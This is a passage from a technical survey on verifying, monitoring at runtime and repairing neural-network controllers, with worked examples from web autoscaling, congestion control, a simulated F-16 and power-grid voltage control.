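The radio controller has 19 inputs and layers of only 32 neurons. The mixed-integer solver resolved every query for the networks with two such layers. With three layers it began to time out, and no solver was best at everything. On the three-layer network with 15 allocation levels, Marabou found up to 30 per cent more violations than the mixed-integer solver. On the three-layer network with 30 levels, only Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query.

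With 15 levels, the three-layer network violated the specifications considerably more often than the two-layer one.

The jump from 3 units to 29, after the inputs shifted by at most 0.001, came from a two-layer network with 30 levels, one of the two networks that complied best with the rules overall. The number of proved queries is therefore a poor guide to how bad the remaining violations are. The jump occurred in a quiet state, where the inputs are low, so checking only the middle of each range would probably have missed it.

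Another violation occurred under heavier use, with queues about half full and many active devices. The 15-level controller chose 9 units, but a small shift in the inputs changed its choice to 1. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so this was not a near-tie between two actions. Dropping from 9 units to 1 could cut off users who need the capacity.

### Monotonicity in databases

The two-copy method also works for networks that aren't controllers. NN4Sys, a collection of verification problems from computer systems, includes a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return, which databases use to plan how to run the query. The monotonicity specifications for this network compare two queries, one with stricter conditions, and require that the stricter query not get the higher estimate. For example, there can't be more films from after 1990 than from after 1980.

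This rule is always correct, so every violation is an error, whereas a controller can sometimes have a good reason to break its rule.

### From one decision to the closed loop

A proof that a policy is monotonic over given input ranges applies at every step of every run, as long as the inputs stay within those ranges. To prove a requirement on a whole run, such as recovery within 3 minutes, a program has to track all possible runs of a closed-loop model at once.

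One way to prove a property over a range of inputs is reachability analysis, which computes a range of values at each step instead of a single value. In the server example, latency in milliseconds equals requests per second per server, and the controller adds at most 3 servers a minute until it has one per 160 requests per second. Suppose there are between 10 and 12 servers when the load jumps to a constant level between 3,000 and 3,400 requests per second.

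| Minutes after the jump | Servers | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–12 | 250–340 |
| 1 | 13–15 | 200–262 |
| 2 | 16–18 | 167–213 |
| 3 | 19–21 | 143–179 |

After 3 minutes, latency is below 200 ms in every case, so four lines of arithmetic prove recovery for all these loads and starting points. The ranges are slightly too wide. The computed minimum of 143 ms combines a load of 3,000 with 21 servers, but the controller stops at 19 servers for that load. The true minimum is about 152 ms. Over many steps, this extra width can build up until the ranges are useless.

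The ARCH competition has a category for proofs of this kind, in which a neural network controls a system described by a set of equations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, with four tools and 12 benchmark systems. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 test cases, found violations in 7, and left 2 undecided. It gave the same verdicts the year before, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and the same 12 systems.

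Most proofs took CORA less than 10 seconds, but the problems are small. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons, and the proof covers 5 seconds of driving after the car ahead brakes. The cars' starting ranges are narrow, with the controlled car's speed between 30 and 30.2. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original starting states.

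The longest run, 40 seconds of a spacecraft docking, remained undecided because the computed ranges grew too wide to prove anything, although the simulated runs looked stable.

How a network is trained can affect verification time more than its size does. In a navigation task, two networks with the same architecture steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

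The result also depends on how everything around the controller is modeled. In one benchmark, a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and CORA tested it at four starting rates of descent. The system was safe for two of them when the modeled pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but for only one when the pilot always chose the worst.

Another tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously, whereas the benchmarks let it act only at fixed intervals. In 2025, this difference in timing led to different results on two systems.

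None of the 12 benchmarks compares two runs. A program that proved the earlier rule about a day with 10 per cent more traffic would have to keep its computed ranges narrow for two copies of the closed loop over a whole day.

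## Monitoring a controller in operation

A monitor has to score a run that hasn't finished. Under the 3-minute recovery requirement, `always[0,3] eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`, the score depends on latencies up to minute 6. After minute 3, the monitor has only the first four: 180, 190, 230 and 260 ms.

### An interval instead of a number

Deshmukh and colleagues replace the single robustness score with an interval that contains every value the score could still have when the run finishes. Once a reading arrives, both ends of its interval equal its margin. Until then, the ends are the lowest and highest margins that the signal can produce. The usual minimum and maximum rules apply separately to the lower ends and the upper ends, and "not" reverses both signs and swaps the ends.

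If the service cancels any request after 1,000 ms, latency lies between 0 and 1,000 ms, and the margin to the 200 ms limit lies between −800 and 200 ms.

| Minute | Latency (ms) | Window from minute 0 | From minute 1 | From minute 2 | From minute 3 | Whole requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 |
| 1 | 190 | 20 to 200 | 10 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 |
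| 2 | 230 | 20 to 200 | 10 to 200 | −30 to 200 | −800 to 200 | −800 to 200 |
| 3 | 260 | 20 | 10 to 200 | −30 to 200 | −60 to 200 | −60 to 20 |

A run is certain to pass once the lower end is above zero and certain to fail once the upper end is below zero. Until either happens, the verdict is "unknown", as it is here after minute 3. The next reading, 240 ms, narrows the interval to between −40 and 10. At minute 5, latency drops to 195 ms and both ends become 5, so the run is certain to pass one minute before its last reading. With the 2-minute deadline, the interval at minute 4 is −40 to −30, so failure is certain two minutes before the end.

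In testing, a simulator can stop as soon as the verdict is certain. Deshmukh and colleagues saved 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time this way in most of their experiments. A simulation typically took several hours, and the monitor added less than 1 per cent to that time.

Contrary to their claim, the rules don't always give the exact range of possible scores. At a future minute, every latency satisfies `latency ≤ 200 or latency ≥ 150` by at least 25 ms, but the rules treat the two comparisons as independent and give a lower bound of −150 ms. The interval still contains every possible score, so a certain verdict is never wrong, though it can come later than necessary.

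A web service runs with no fixed end time, but its monitor doesn't have to store the whole history. For `always eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`, where `always` has no end time, the monitor needs only the lowest score among the completed windows and the last few readings. But Deshmukh and colleagues show that if `eventually` has no time limit either, the score of the trace so far is the margin of the newest reading, whatever happened before.

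RTAMT, the Python library described earlier, handles future operators by waiting. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite each formula to refer only to the past and evaluate it once the last reading it needs has arrived. This is simple, but it delays every part of the formula by the same amount. Suppose that at every minute the service must have at least 12 servers and must return to 200 ms within 5 minutes. The rewritten formula checks the server count from five minutes ago, so it reports a drop to 11 servers five minutes late, whereas the interval monitor reports it immediately. Splitting the requirement into two formulas also removes the delay in the server check.

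### When one failure hides the next

Each new reading rules out some ways the run could continue and never adds any, so the robustness interval can only narrow. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, prove this for every formula. A verdict is therefore final. This suits a test that stops at the first failure, but a controller in operation keeps running, and its operators need to know about the next failure.

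In one example, a car must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds the limit at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the upper end of the robustness interval falls to −5. The car slows down, then exceeds the limit again between times 40 and 45, but the upper end stays at −5 throughout. Earlier researchers restarted the monitor after each breach, which separates the two breaches but still doesn't show that the first was easing after time 30.

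Zhang and colleagues' causation monitors report whether the newest reading contributes to a violation. One version answers yes or no, and another measures how far the reading is from contributing, a distance that can rise again after a failure. To calculate this distance, the monitor assigns the highest possible margin to every comparison on an older reading, so that only the newest reading can lower the result. For "eventually" and "or", the monitor also checks whether the rest of the formula has already failed.

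For a day-long version of the recovery requirement, these rules reduce to the highest margin among the last four readings. Suppose latency is 180, 240 and 260 ms in minutes 0 to 2 and continues as follows:

| Minute | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (ms) | 250 | 230 | 190 | 185 | 220 | 240 | 225 | 215 | 195 |
| Upper end of the interval | 20 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
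| Causation distance | 20 | −30 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | −15 | 5 |

The service misses its deadline at minute 4 and again at minute 10, but the upper end doesn't change at the second, milder miss. The lowest causation distance so far always equals the upper end, so the new monitor loses no information. Zhang and colleagues report that it doesn't take significantly more time to run.

For a requirement this simple, scoring each four-minute window separately would give the same numbers. The method is more useful when a formula combines several signals. In another example, a car that exceeds a speed of 10 must start slowing down within 5 time units. The car passes 10 at time 20 and keeps accelerating until time 30. The violation is certain at time 25, and each reading until time 30 adds to it. The causation distance is −3 at time 30 and +5 at time 35, after the car has started to brake.

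### Forecasting the rest of the run

After minute 3 of the first example, the interval ran from −60 to 20 because it allowed for latencies of 0 or 1,000 ms a minute later. A forecast can rule out such jumps, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a forecaster's past errors to bound its next one. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply it to monitoring. Without their allowance for changed conditions, the basic method is:

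1. Train a model to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. Collect K more runs, the calibration runs, which the model did not see in training. For each, make a forecast at minute 3 and record by how much its score exceeds the real one.
3. Sort these K errors and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted error rate.
4. In operation, make a forecast, compute its score and subtract that error.

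With probability at least 1 − δ, the real score is then no lower than the result. This holds no matter how poor the forecaster is, because a poor forecaster only makes the subtracted error larger.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the monitor subtracts the 95th smallest error from the forecast score. Suppose it forecasts latencies of 235, 190 and 180 ms for minutes 4 to 6, which would give a score of 10. If the 95th smallest error is 8 ms, the real score is at least 2 with 95 per cent probability, so the monitor can predict a pass. If that error is 15 ms, the lower bound is −5 and the monitor can't predict a pass.

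Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that bounds each comparison separately. It shows which limit is at risk but gives looser results than the version above.

The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all runs together, not to the runs for which the monitor predicts a pass. On 1,000 days, about 50 real scores may fall below their bounds. If the monitor predicted a pass on only 100 of the 1,000 days, half of those predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

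The guarantee covers only one check per run. A monitor that makes a new forecast every minute for 25 minutes has 25 chances to be wrong. An engineer can restore a single 95 per cent guarantee covering all 25 checks by recording the largest error over those checks in each calibration run.

### When deployment differs from calibration

The guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Retraining the controller, new customers, or calibration in a simulator can break this assumption. The monitor can also break it if an alarm hands control to a fallback controller, because the rest of the run then no longer resembles calibration runs without a fallback.

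Zhao, Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a known limit, ε, on how far apart the two distributions are, and enlarge the error bound to match. They measure the distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it makes the correction easy to calculate. If ε is 0.03 by this measure, an event with a probability of 98 per cent in calibration has a probability of at least 95 per cent in deployment. The engineer can calibrate at 98 per cent to get a 95 per cent guarantee, which takes at least 49 calibration runs instead of 19. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite error bound is enough for a 95 per cent guarantee.

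In practice, ε is often unknown, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. An engineer could try to estimate ε from deployed runs, but with enough runs, calibrating on them directly would be simpler. The method is most useful early in a deployment, when ε is largely a guess.

### A shield for a simulated F-16

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses a monitor of this kind to change a learned controller's actions. The controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter every 0.1 seconds to hold a target airspeed. In normal conditions, airspeed must stay within 5 per cent of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

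The conformal shield forecasts airspeed with a linear formula, adds an error margin from calibration runs, and computes the worst-case robustness within that margin. It considers only throttle settings close to the previous one. If any of these settings keeps the worst-case robustness positive, the shield applies the least restrictive one that does. Otherwise, it applies the setting with the highest worst-case robustness. For comparison, a simpler shield only limits how fast the throttle can change.

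They trained the controller once and then made the conditions harder, with noisy readings, delays, a cap on the throttle and a different aerodynamic model. They tightened the requirement at the same time. Each number is how many of 20 runs met it:

| Conditions | Requirement | Controller alone | Rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within 5% for the last 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
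| Mild stress | Within 4% for the last 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate stress | Within 3% for the last 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong stress | Within 2% for the last 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield clearly does better than the controller alone. It beats the rate limit by four runs in 20, which could be chance, and both shields have the same average robustness value, 0.017.

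The method doesn't provide the strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions that Beirami and Islam describe. They calibrated the forecast in normal conditions and set δ to 0.30, so even in those conditions the error margin is only guaranteed to hold 70 per cent of the time for a single step. The shield then applies the one-step formula six times to look 0.6 seconds ahead, while the requirement covers at least 5 seconds. The 19 successes are encouraging test results, but they don't establish a guarantee.

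The shield also slows the controller. When the target speed changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the controller settled in 2.3 seconds alone, 4.7 seconds with the rate limit and 6.3 seconds with the conformal shield.

### Clocks that disagree and readings that arrive late

The examples so far assume that all readings reach the monitor in order and with correct times. In a web service, different machines may record latency and the number of servers, and their clocks differ slightly. Suppose two copies of a database must never be offline together. The first is offline from 10.0 to 12.0 seconds and the second from 12.1 to 14.0, each by its own clock. The outages didn't overlap if the clocks agree to within 0.05 seconds, but they may have if the clocks can differ by 0.5 seconds.

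In *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems*, Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour (2023) assume that a synchronisation service, such as the Network Time Protocol, keeps all clocks within a known distance ε of each other. Each machine sends its signals to a central monitor in segments. A logic solver then searches for a violation of the formula by stretching or compressing the timelines by less than ε, without changing the order of events on any machine. If it finds none, no violation has happened yet.

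The monitor carries the unfinished part of the formula into the next segment. If a condition must hold for 5 seconds and has held throughout a 3-second segment, it must also hold for the first 2 seconds of the next segment.

The method can't miss a violation, but it can report ones that didn't happen. In simulations, Momtaz and colleagues monitored the combined pressure of two water tanks for an hour and the distance between two drones for half an hour. They counted every pair of signal pieces that could violate the requirement:

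| Clock difference (s) | Tanks: real violations | Tanks: reported | Drones: real violations | Drones: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 25 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 42 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 86 | 2 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 160 | 6 | 84 |

When the clocks were half a second apart, more than 90 per cent of the reports were false in both systems. Momtaz and colleagues explain that false reports are unavoidable without a shared clock. Also searching for an alignment that satisfies the requirement would at least separate definite violations from possible ones.

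The monitor took about half a second to check each one-second segment from four tanks, so it could keep up with the system. A clock difference of 0.05 seconds rarely matters for an autoscaler with deadlines in minutes, but it matters when a requirement depends on the order of events separated by less than that difference.

A monitor can treat a late reading like a future one. In the latency example, suppose the reading for minute 5 is delayed and the one for minute 6, 185 ms, arrives first. The interval is then −30 to 10. When the missing reading of 195 ms arrives, the interval narrows to exactly 5. A monitor that reused the last known latency, 240 ms, would wrongly report a failure with a score of −30.

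### Requirements about many machines

Some requirements concern a group of machines, such as "every server always has at least three healthy neighbours that can take over its work". Plain STL can express this only by listing every possible group of three. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds operators for such requirements. The engineer describes the connections between machines as a graph, and the operators count the neighbours that satisfy a condition and whose connection has a suitable weight, such as a short enough delay. In one example, meant to protect a web server from overload, each request is an incoming connection, and the formula requires that their number never exceed a limit.

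Each machine can run its own monitor if it has the layout of the graph, even if it doesn't have every neighbour's state. The monitor counts the neighbours that certainly satisfy the condition and those that might. Suppose a server has five neighbours and needs three healthy ones. It passes if at least three are certainly healthy and fails if at least three are certainly unhealthy. With two healthy, one unhealthy and two unknown, the result is "unknown".

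They tested this on October 2024 records from Jersey City's 118-station bike-sharing system. One requirement limited how many nearby stations could fill up at the same time as a busy station. A monitor with all the data found that the requirement held on 12 days and failed on 19. The busy station's own monitor, with data from nearby stations only, reported 12 passes, no failures and 19 unknowns. Its definite verdicts are always correct, so the unknown days were the days the requirement failed. An alarm raised only for definite failures would have missed all 19.

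Zhao, Yu and colleagues' logic originally gave only true or false. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) adds robustness values and explains why the usual minimum and maximum suit it poorly. For "at least three healthy neighbours", the usual score is the margin of the third-best neighbour. A server with exactly three healthy neighbours can therefore score the same as one with five, although the second could lose two and still meet the requirement. The score for a group likewise depends only on its worst member. The new framework can also include the number of qualifying neighbours in the score.

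### What an alarm should trigger

The simplest response to an alarm is to log it with the controller's inputs, decisions and version, so that an engineer can replay the run. The monitor can also alert a person or hand control to a fallback. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this last arrangement, known as runtime assurance, as a way to use components that nobody has been able to verify. A monitor detects the problem, and a trusted mechanism returns the system to safe operation, possibly with worse performance. For the autoscaler, the fallback could be an ordinary threshold rule.

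A fallback helps only if it takes over while the system can still recover. In the failing run that the search found earlier, failure was certain three minutes after load jumped, but the service was already unable to meet the deadline when the jump happened. It needed 20 servers within three minutes, but it had 10 and could add 3 a minute, so it could reach only 19. A fallback with the same limit would also have missed the deadline.

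The monitor therefore needs to check a condition that comes before the failure. In that simulator, a service with at least 11 servers can reach 20 in three minutes, which is enough for the maximum load of 4,000. The monitor can check `always (servers ≥ 11)` without waiting, and if the condition is violated before load jumps, there is still time to act. In a real service, the engineer would need reliable estimates of the largest jump in load and of how fast new servers start.

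A monitor that checks every minute and is wrong 1 per cent of the time raises about 14 false alarms a day, and the people who receive them will soon stop looking. The monitor's sensitivity should depend on what the alarm does. Suppose an unnecessary switch to the fallback wastes 5 server-hours and a missed failure is as bad as wasting 495. Switching is then the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 1 per cent. Waking an engineer at that level would make little sense, since 99 out of 100 calls could be false.

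The fallback also needs testing, especially from the states in which it would take over, since a rule that works from a normal state may not recover from a bad one. If the learned controller takes over again as soon as latency looks normal, the two controllers can alternate every few minutes, and the service may oscillate even though each is stable on its own. Requiring several quiet minutes before switching back reduces this risk.

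### Trend checks while the system runs

A trend check compares the newest reading with earlier ones, so its result is available immediately. To check that the server count doesn't fall while load rises, a monitor has to store only the previous load and the highest server count since load began to rise. It resets that maximum whenever load falls, and raises an alarm if the current count is more than d servers below it.

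On the five-minute trace from the first section, with d = 0, this monitor raises an alarm at minute 4, although the decision there was probably reasonable. An alarm like this should be logged but shouldn't trigger the fallback.

The Mann-Kendall test is less sensitive to such single steps but slower to detect a change. If the controller begins to remove servers while load climbs, earlier rises in a window of the last 60 readings can hide the change for many minutes. Updating the test takes little computation, since each new reading replaces 59 old comparisons with 59 new ones.

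If the monitor can run the network, it can also check policy monotonicity at the states the system visits. Each minute, it compares the current decision with the one the network would make at a slightly higher load. It can also test input robustness by applying small random shifts to the input, although a few shifts can miss a narrow jump in the output.

If a network verifier has already proved a rule for certain input ranges, the monitor can check that the current inputs lie within them. This check is an "always" formula with no delay. Aurora's proofs probably leave out uncongested networks, so this monitor would raise alarms in normal operation.

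## Repairing a controller that fails

A failing controller can be repaired only if some controller could pass the test, which is worth checking first. The simulated web service can meet its 3-minute deadline if it always keeps at least 11 servers. A 1-minute deadline would require at least 17 at all times, however the controller is trained, because the service needs 20 at the highest load and can add only 3 a minute.

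If the requirement is feasible, an engineer can retrain the controller on the failures, patch the failing decisions, reward meeting the requirement during training, build the requirement into the network, or keep the controller away from the inputs it handles badly.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The obvious repair is to add the failing conditions to the training set and continue training. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) alternates training with a search for starting states and environments that still give a negative robustness value, so that the next round can train on them.

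The training runs have to begin well before the failure. In the failing run from the search section, more practice at adding servers after the jump won't help, because the mistake was running only 10 servers while traffic was low. *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting a controller after a failed proof, therefore starts from the states that violate the requirement and works backwards, one recorded action at a time, to compute the states that led to them. If the failure is that the system never reached its goal, *VESPA* has to go back much further, because the mistake could be anywhere in the run.

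Training on one counterexample can also fix too little. It might produce the autoscaler that aims for 150 requests per second per server, which passes the recorded run but fails on a slightly larger jump. Training on jumps of different sizes and timings around each counterexample reduces this risk. But if too much of the training uses extreme jumps, the controller may learn to keep spare servers running all day for an event that happens once a year.

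### Patching the decisions that fail

Retraining changes the whole network, including decisions that were fine. A much smaller patch for the autoscaler could be a rule that it never runs fewer than 11 servers. This rule changes decisions only at loads of 1,600 or less, which is 4 per cent of the load range, and adds one server there.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, compute such patches automatically. Their program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. It works as follows:

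1. It computes the range of states the system can reach, step by step, until part of a range becomes unsafe.
2. It looks for a different action in the cell that led there. If no action helps, it goes back a step and looks for one that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
3. A solver picks one action for each cell so that all the fixes hold together, and stays close to the original controller where it can.
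4. The program checks the patched controller again from the first step that changed.

If the repair method gets back to the start without finding a fix, it returns "unknown". The comparison with retraining used a car that must not hit the slower car ahead. Some methods received a list of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, while others received only the information that a crash is bad.

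| Method | Knows the hopeless states | Time | Decisions changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples, same type of controller | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples, ReLU network | Yes | 29 min | 48% | Yes |
| ReachECO | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| Retraining with an STL reward, ReLU network | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

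Retraining on counterexamples ended in a proof, but it changed nearly every decision of one controller. Retraining with an STL reward was unstable, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in all test runs. The average reward of the five patched controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the patches didn't reduce performance in this case.

Another controller in the study, for a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then obtained a proof. The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. The patch may have fixed rare failures there, or may only have removed false alarms caused by ranges that were too wide.

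An ordinary neural network has no cells to patch. Kresse and colleagues also tried adding a small correcting network to a ReLU controller. The addition changed only 1.2 per cent of decisions, but their verifier did not support the patched network, so there was no proof. All of their test systems had few state variables.

Local repair also helps when the surroundings change after deployment. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a controller with a barrier certificate. The certificate is a function of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to go from zero or below to positive in one step. These conditions prevent any run from reaching an unsafe state. When a new obstacle appears, they draw a box around it and repair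 only what lies inside. They first adjust the certificate alone, then the certificate and the controller together, and as a last resort retrain inside the box. The old and new certificates must also be compatible wherever the system crosses the edge of the box.

The local repair worked for every new obstacle on the four benchmarks, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining worked, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The local repair lowered the reward by 16.2 per cent, which is a lot if the obstacle is permanent and there is time for a slower repair.

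### Training on the distance to a proof

A verifier normally returns only pass or fail. This is a poor training signal, because a bad controller still fails after almost every improvement. In *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), since renamed Canopy, the verifier instead returns a number, which training uses as part of the reward.

Canopy starts from Orca, a learned congestion controller. Orca adjusts the congestion window, which is the amount of data a computer may have in transit. A hand-written rule called Cubic proposes a window, and Orca's network multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. Canopy's performance property has two parts. If packets have recently waited in long queues, the window must not grow, and if the queues have been nearly empty, it must not shrink. Each training step works as follows:

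1. The verifier takes the network's current inputs and replaces the recent queueing delays with a range, once for long delays and once for short ones. The other inputs keep their measured values.
2. It splits each range into five slices and uses bound propagation to compute the smallest and largest window the network could choose.
3. It calculates what share of those possible choices the property allows.
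4. It averages the shares for long and short delays. The reward is 75 per cent Orca's usual reward, which favours high throughput and low delay, and 25 per cent this average.

Suppose queues are nearly empty and the computed change in the window lies between −10 and +30 packets. Only changes from 0 to +30 are allowed, so the score is 0.75. If training narrows the range to between −2 and +30, the score rises to 0.94, although a yes-or-no verifier would still report a failure. But any range that lies entirely on the wrong side of zero scores 0, whether the network shrinks the window by 1 packet or by 100.

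Yang and colleagues tested Canopy on 22 recorded or artificial network conditions, against Orca and three hand-written rules, Cubic, Vegas and BBR. On links with small buffers, Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's, and it used slightly more of the available bandwidth. With large buffers, its delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, but it used 7.5 per cent less bandwidth on the most variable links. Canopy's delays were far below Cubic's. It used 2 to 7 per cent more bandwidth than Vegas, which reacts to delay. Compared with BBR, which estimates the available bandwidth, it had lower delays in most settings but used up to 8 per cent less bandwidth.

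They also trained a version to be robust to errors in its inputs. When they added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the measured delay, Orca lost up to 18 per cent of its bandwidth use, while this version lost at most 2 per cent.

Canopy does not guarantee that its controller satisfies the property. The verifier could prove each part of the performance property at about 50 to 71 per cent of time steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for Orca. The property is again a weighted term in a reward, so the controller can trade it against throughput. Raising its weight from 25 to 75 per cent cut delays by another 42 per cent and lowered bandwidth use by 10.1 per cent. Training is also slower, at 6.2 rounds per second instead of 29.6.

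As Orca trained normally, its reward rose while its score on the property fell, so a rising reward does not show that a controller is getting better at satisfying the property.

### Robustness values as rewards

Canopy's property concerns single decisions. For a requirement on a whole run, the robustness value looks like a ready-made reward, but it is hard to learn from for several reasons:

- It arrives at the end. A 25-minute run of the autoscaler contains 25 decisions and returns one number, such as −7.9, which doesn't show which decision was wrong.
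- It usually depends on one moment, so improving any other minute earns nothing.
- It depends on history. Suppose latency is 230 ms. With a 3-minute deadline, this is harmless if the breach began a minute ago and urgent if it began three minutes ago, but the controller's inputs may be identical in both cases.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) fixes the times in advance. For a robot that must visit both A and B within 160 steps, the program might pick step 35 for A and step 120 for B, which turns the task into a series of goals. The controller can then earn a reward at every step for getting closer to the current goal. During training, the program learns to predict which schedules will work and favours those.

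They measured what each part adds, using ten tasks for a point that moves on a plane:

| Reward | Extra inputs for the controller | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value only | Time and progress | 12% |
| Robustness value, penalty for breaking a constraint | Time and progress | 47% |
| The same, plus distance to the current goal | Time and progress | 85% |
| The same, plus distance to the current goal | Time only | 48% |
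| The same, plus distance to the current goal | None | 11% |
| Full method | All | 89% |

The reward at each step and the memory of past progress were both necessary. On harder systems, the full method succeeded in 86 per cent of cases with a simulated quadrotor and 62 per cent with a four-legged robot, while most other methods stayed below 10 per cent. The method does not handle "or" or an "eventually" inside an "always", so it cannot be used for the autoscaler's recovery requirement.

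That requirement does fit the approach in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026). A reward machine is a small program that runs beside the controller, tracks progress on the formula and gives rewards. In the server example, it would start a clock whenever latency exceeds 200 ms. The controller receives the clock as an extra input, so it can distinguish a new breach from an old one. The machine divides one unit of weight among the obligations it is tracking. At each step, the controller receives a reward proportional to the total weight, excluding the shares of open and missed deadlines. An open deadline's share counts again once the controller meets the deadline, but a missed deadline's share is lost permanently. The total reward, with later rewards discounted, can reach its maximum of 1 only if the controller satisfies the formula with probability 1.

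They tested this on five simulated systems, including a pole on a cart and a robot hand. A position had to rise above 3, then fall below −3, and never leave the range from −6 to 6. For comparison, they trained controllers on the robustness value and gave them either up to 500 past readings or a recurrent network, which can learn its own memory. When they added a rule that the position must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, those controllers did much worse, while the reward machine still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all test runs. The machine has a fixed number of memory slots, 50 in these tests, and treats any deadline that doesn't fit as missed. The autoscaler would need only three, since at most three 3-minute deadlines can be open at once when readings arrive every minute.

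In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) remove the formula from training. They first compute a tube, a region for each moment such that any run that stays inside satisfies the formula. The reward at each step is the tube's radius minus the distance to its centre, and the controller needs only the time as an extra input. For a wheeled robot with a 35-second task, computing the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour. The method gives no hard guarantee, since a simulated cart briefly left its tube before recovering.

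A tube fixed in advance suits a robot with a timetable better than a web service. A service that kept latency to at most 200 ms at minutes 3, 7, 11 and so on would meet the recovery requirement. But if load jumped at minute 7, this tube would require the service to recover immediately, although the recovery requirement allows three minutes.

### Networks that cannot break the rule

A network can also be monotonic by construction, so that no training run can produce a violation. The simplest way is to allow no negative weights on any path from the load input to the server count. With ReLU neurons, however, the count then cannot level off as load grows, because its rate of increase can never fall.

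The small network from the verification section, servers = 4 + 12·max(0, x − 0.2) − 10·max(0, x − 0.6), has a negative weight but is still monotonic. Its slope is 0, then 12, then 12 − 10 = 2. A one-input network of this form is monotonic if the running total of its weights never becomes negative. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses networks of this kind, called stacked ReLU monotonic networks. Training can enforce the condition by adjusting a set of numbers and using their squares as the slopes.

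A network built to be monotonic can't break the rule even when an exception is justified. For example, if an autoscaler's designers require that higher latency never lower the server count, the network can't remove servers when an overloaded database causes the delay and fewer servers would help. Testing for monotonicity instead would leave that decision possible but flag it for an engineer to review.

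Liu and colleagues instead build an STL requirement into the controller. Its last layer solves a small optimization problem at each moment to keep the action close to the one the network proposes while satisfying constraints derived from the formula. The constraints apply during both training and operation. The method needs a model of the system. The optimization problem may also have no solution if the limits on the action are too tight, so training rewards the controller for avoiding such situations as well as for a high robustness value.

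### Monotonic rules in power grids

In a power grid, a monotonic rule at each connection point, or bus, can guarantee that the whole grid is stable. Suppose each bus measures how far its voltage is from the target, eᵢ, and lowers its reactive power (the part of the power flow that mainly affects voltage) at a rate uᵢ(eᵢ). In the usual simplified model, the voltages depend on all the reactive powers through a symmetric, positive definite matrix X. The quantity V = ½·eᵀX⁻¹e is then positive unless every voltage is on target, and its rate of change is:

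dV/dt = −eᵀX⁻¹X·u(e) = −(e₁u₁(e₁) + e₂u₂(e₂) + …)

If each uᵢ is an increasing function that passes through zero, eᵢ and uᵢ(eᵢ) always have the same sign. Every term in the bracket is then positive or zero, so V falls until all voltages reach their targets. The matrix X cancels out, so no bus needs information about the others. The proof holds for any such functions, so reinforcement learning can choose their shapes.

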